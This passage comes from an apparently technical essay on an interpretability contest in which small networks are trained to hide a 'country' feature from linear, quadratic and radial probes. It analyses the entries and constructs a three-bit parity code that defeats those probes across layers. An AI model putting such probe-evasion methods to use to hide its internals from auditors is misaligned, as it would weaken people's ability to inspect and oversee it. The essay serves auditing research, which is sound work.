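The locker code looks much stranger, because the network stores "country" in different coordinates depending on the text. Three other features, "question", "number" and "color", act as a three-bit address that selects one of the eight lockers. The selected locker holds the country value, its partner holds the opposite value, and the other six stay neutral.

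A quadratic probe nevertheless had an accuracy of about 0.99, and we can work out why from the description. There are eight addresses but only four pairs of lockers, so each pair serves two addresses. Suppose those two addresses always differ in the same bit. We call the lockers in a pair A and B, and write the bit as 1 when the address selects A and −1 when it selects B. If a locker holds 2 for yes, 0 for no and 1 when neutral, the selected pair looks like this:

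| Address bit | Country | A | B | A − B | Bit × (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | no | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 | yes | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| −1 | no | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The difference A − B averages 0 for both country texts and other texts, so a linear probe cannot use it to tell them apart. Multiplying it by the address bit gives 2 for every country text and −2 for all other texts. The three neutral pairs each have a difference of 0, so a probe can add up the differences from all four pairs without identifying which pair is in use. The layer stores the address bit as a direction, so the whole calculation is a product of two linear scores. This is the same XOR pattern despite the eight lockers, and the feature has rank 2.

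The entrant chose eight lockers because that was the largest version that trained well. But more lockers make the code easier for polynomial probes to read, because fewer addresses share each pair. If all eight addresses shared a single pair, and the product of the three address bits determined which locker held the country value, a probe would need degree 4.

The locker network does better on the other requirements. Its country predictions are 98.9% accurate, and rewriting the selected pair flips 94.5% of them. Setting every locker to neutral reduces the accuracy to 50.3% and leaves six of the other seven features almost unchanged. An MLP probe on the 56 coordinates outside the lockers still scores 0.666, so a weak copy of the country information remains there.

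Rewriting a pair that the address hadn't selected also flipped the country prediction 28.7% of the time. Such flips wouldn't occur in a network that followed the address strictly, but they would be common in one that added up the differences from all four pairs, as the quadratic probe can. The network may therefore rely partly on the same shortcut.

The evidence that a network uses its representation of "country" is most thorough for the two networks with prescribed shapes, the shell and the helix. Setting the three reserved coordinates to zero reduced the AUC for "country" to 0.53 in the shell network and 0.57 in the helix network. Replacing them with values typical of the other class moved the country logit 73 times as much as the other logits on average in the shell network, and 47 times as much in the helix network.

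Both networks' linear AUCs are too high to attribute to chance. On 1,500 balanced texts, they would be eight and nearly seven standard deviations above 0.5. The shells would fail the stricter standard even if their linear AUC were at chance, because a quadratic probe can measure distance from their centre.

Distance from a helix isn't a quadratic function, so the helix is a better candidate for a strange representation. But some quadratic probe should still do at least slightly better than guessing. In the design, texts of both classes surround the same curve, with country texts close to it and the others farther out. Offsets from the curve average zero in every direction, so each class's total variance is the variance along the curve plus the average squared distance from it. The average squared distance is larger for texts without a country, so the two classes have different covariances,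 which a quadratic probe can use. To prevent this, a designer would have to make the covariances match, as they do in the concentric circles example.

Hiding "country" also seems to have made the other features harder to read. If the reported averages cover all eight labels, the network's mean AUC on the other seven fell from above 0.995 to about 0.96 with the shells and 0.95 with the helix. An auditor would have to retest these controls rather than rely on the near-perfect scores from the puzzle's own network.

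The study that tried a ring within one layer also built one in the change between two layers' activations. A linear probe on the ring's two reserved coordinates scored 0.32, apparently an accuracy, which the study describes as chance.

This geometry can produce a score that far below 0.5 by accident, even though the score looks like a signal that an auditor could reverse. All the negative texts are at nearly the same point, so a line classifies them all the same way. If the line passes just to one side of the centre, it gets every negative text and half of the circle right, so accuracy is 75% with balanced classes. If it passes just to the other side, accuracy is 25%. The AUC is 0.5 in both cases, which is one reason to define chance by AUC and log loss rather than accuracy.

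The ring fails the standard for other reasons. Squared distance from the centre is enough to decode it, and linear probes can read sentiment from the full update and at every layer. The team wanted a code that exists only in the transition between layers and achieved this in the reserved coordinates, but an auditor would never need to look there.

Another entrant reportedly built a globe into the layer and placed each country text at its country's latitude and longitude. The description doesn't include probe scores. Most countries lie north of the equator, so the average position of the country texts probably isn't the centre of the globe. Unless the other texts have the same average position, a linear probe would do better than chance here too.

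### Can any network pass?

Taken literally, the requirement about neighbouring layers cannot be met at the layer BlueDot chose. Only one hidden layer comes after it, and the network computes each output by taking a weighted sum of that last hidden layer's values and converting the sum into a probability. The output weights for "country" are therefore a linear probe on the last hidden layer, and this probe must succeed if the network predicts "country" accurately. In any network that ends this way, a linear probe can recover the network's answers from the last hidden layer.

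The standard therefore can't count every readable copy of the feature against the claim. Under a sensible version, the claimant must name a stretch of at least three consecutive layers in which all the listed probes fail. The feature may be readable before the stretch, and it must become readable afterwards, because the standard requires that it be recovered. In a language model, the claimant must also check the other tokens that later layers can draw on, because a copy there could bypass the stretch through attention.

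A three-bit parity can meet this version. Suppose h₁ is 1 for texts that contain a number and −1 for the rest, and h₂ does the same for questions. Let c be 1 for texts that mention a country and −1 for the rest, and let the layer store

h₃ = c × h₁ × h₂

Multiplying the three coordinates together gives c, so the layer determines "country". If all the labels are balanced and independent, linear and quadratic probes gain nothing. Centred radial probes also fail, because reversing the sign of every coordinate reverses c but leaves a point's distance from the centre unchanged, whatever the metric. Each distance is therefore equally common among texts with and without a country.

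The next layer needs only three ReLU units to recover the feature. With s = h₁ + h₂ + h₃, the expression

½ReLU(s + 3) − ReLU(s + 1) + ReLU(s − 1)

is 1 for every country text and 0 for every other text. Flipping the sign of h₃ changes the answer for "country" and for nothing else, so the code also passes the test of use. It can stay hidden for as many layers as the claimant likes. Adding 2 to each coordinate turns −1 and 1 into 1 and 3, which a ReLU leaves unchanged, so each layer can simply copy the numbers to the next. With one more hidden layer than BlueDot's network has, there is room for a hidden stretch of three layers with a readable layer on each side. Entrants were free to add one, since the task was to train a model of their own.

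This example is idealized, and real activations are noisier. An auditor could also find the hidden feature by splitting the texts into four groups according to "number" and "question" and fitting a linear probe within each group. It is still harder to find than the puzzle's "country", because finding "country" only requires splitting the texts by "food".

### The choice of probes

Whether the parity code passes depends on which radial probes are on the list. If we had included radial probes with adjustable centres, the code would have failed, because a band around one corner of the cube classifies most of the corners correctly.

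Any choice of probes could reasonably be called arbitrary. Adding MLP probes wouldn't make the standard neutral, because the network's own later layers form an MLP that reads the feature. In BlueDot's architecture, one hidden layer and an output are enough to do this. An MLP probe of the same size can therefore recover any feature that the network predicts accurately, provided that training finds the right weights. A standard that required every such probe to fail would contradict the requirement that the network recover the feature.

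The representation being compared against gives a natural place to end the list of probes. "Stranger" implies a comparison, so the list should include at least one simple probe that can read the representation to beat. For the puzzle's network, that means a quadratic probe. If a later contest began from the parity code, entrants would have to defeat probes of degree 3.

A claim that a feature is hidden should also name the probes used, for example "hidden from linear, quadratic and centred radial probes across three layers". If somebody later reads the feature with a band around a different centre, the claim is still true, and the result shows which probe to try next. A claim that the feature is simply "nonlinear" or "invisible" is much harder to test.

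### Contrived codes

The parity code is also highly contrived. Countries have nothing to do with numbers or questions, and a network that already had a linear copy of "country" would gain nothing by scrambling it. A standard that such a code can pass and every published entry fails may seem to reward obscurity for its own sake.

Hewitt describes a similar difficulty with existing counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. Some, such as the circles for days of the week, can look like richer structures that are still linearly decodable. Others come from networks that aren't obviously similar to large language models, and a parity built by hand would be easy to dismiss for the same reason. Hewitt also accepts that better networks tend to build simple representations of complex concepts, which gives some reason to expect that ordinary training rarely produces anything like that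 parity.

The objection is not decisive, because the standard is meant to establish how hard a feature is to find, not whether its representation is likely or important. Contrived codes are useful for that purpose because an auditor can try out a method on a network whose answer somebody already knows, as BlueDot's entrants did. Finding out whether ordinary training produces such codes requires audits of ordinary models. Anyone reporting that a feature meets the standard should therefore say how the network was trained. Finding a feature that passed only the linear and quadratic tests in an ordinary language model would be more important than finding one that passed all the tests in a hand-built network.

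The entries suggest that training pressure produces less exotic codes than a designer might choose. The locker code appeared only while several training goals enforced it together. When training discouraged only linear readability, the network with two clumps learned a shape that squaring one coordinate probably reveals. One small network is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the puzzle's model, if that model was trained in a similar way. An auditor who learns that developers penalized a model for what linear probes could detect should therefore try a quadratic probe before anything more elaborate.
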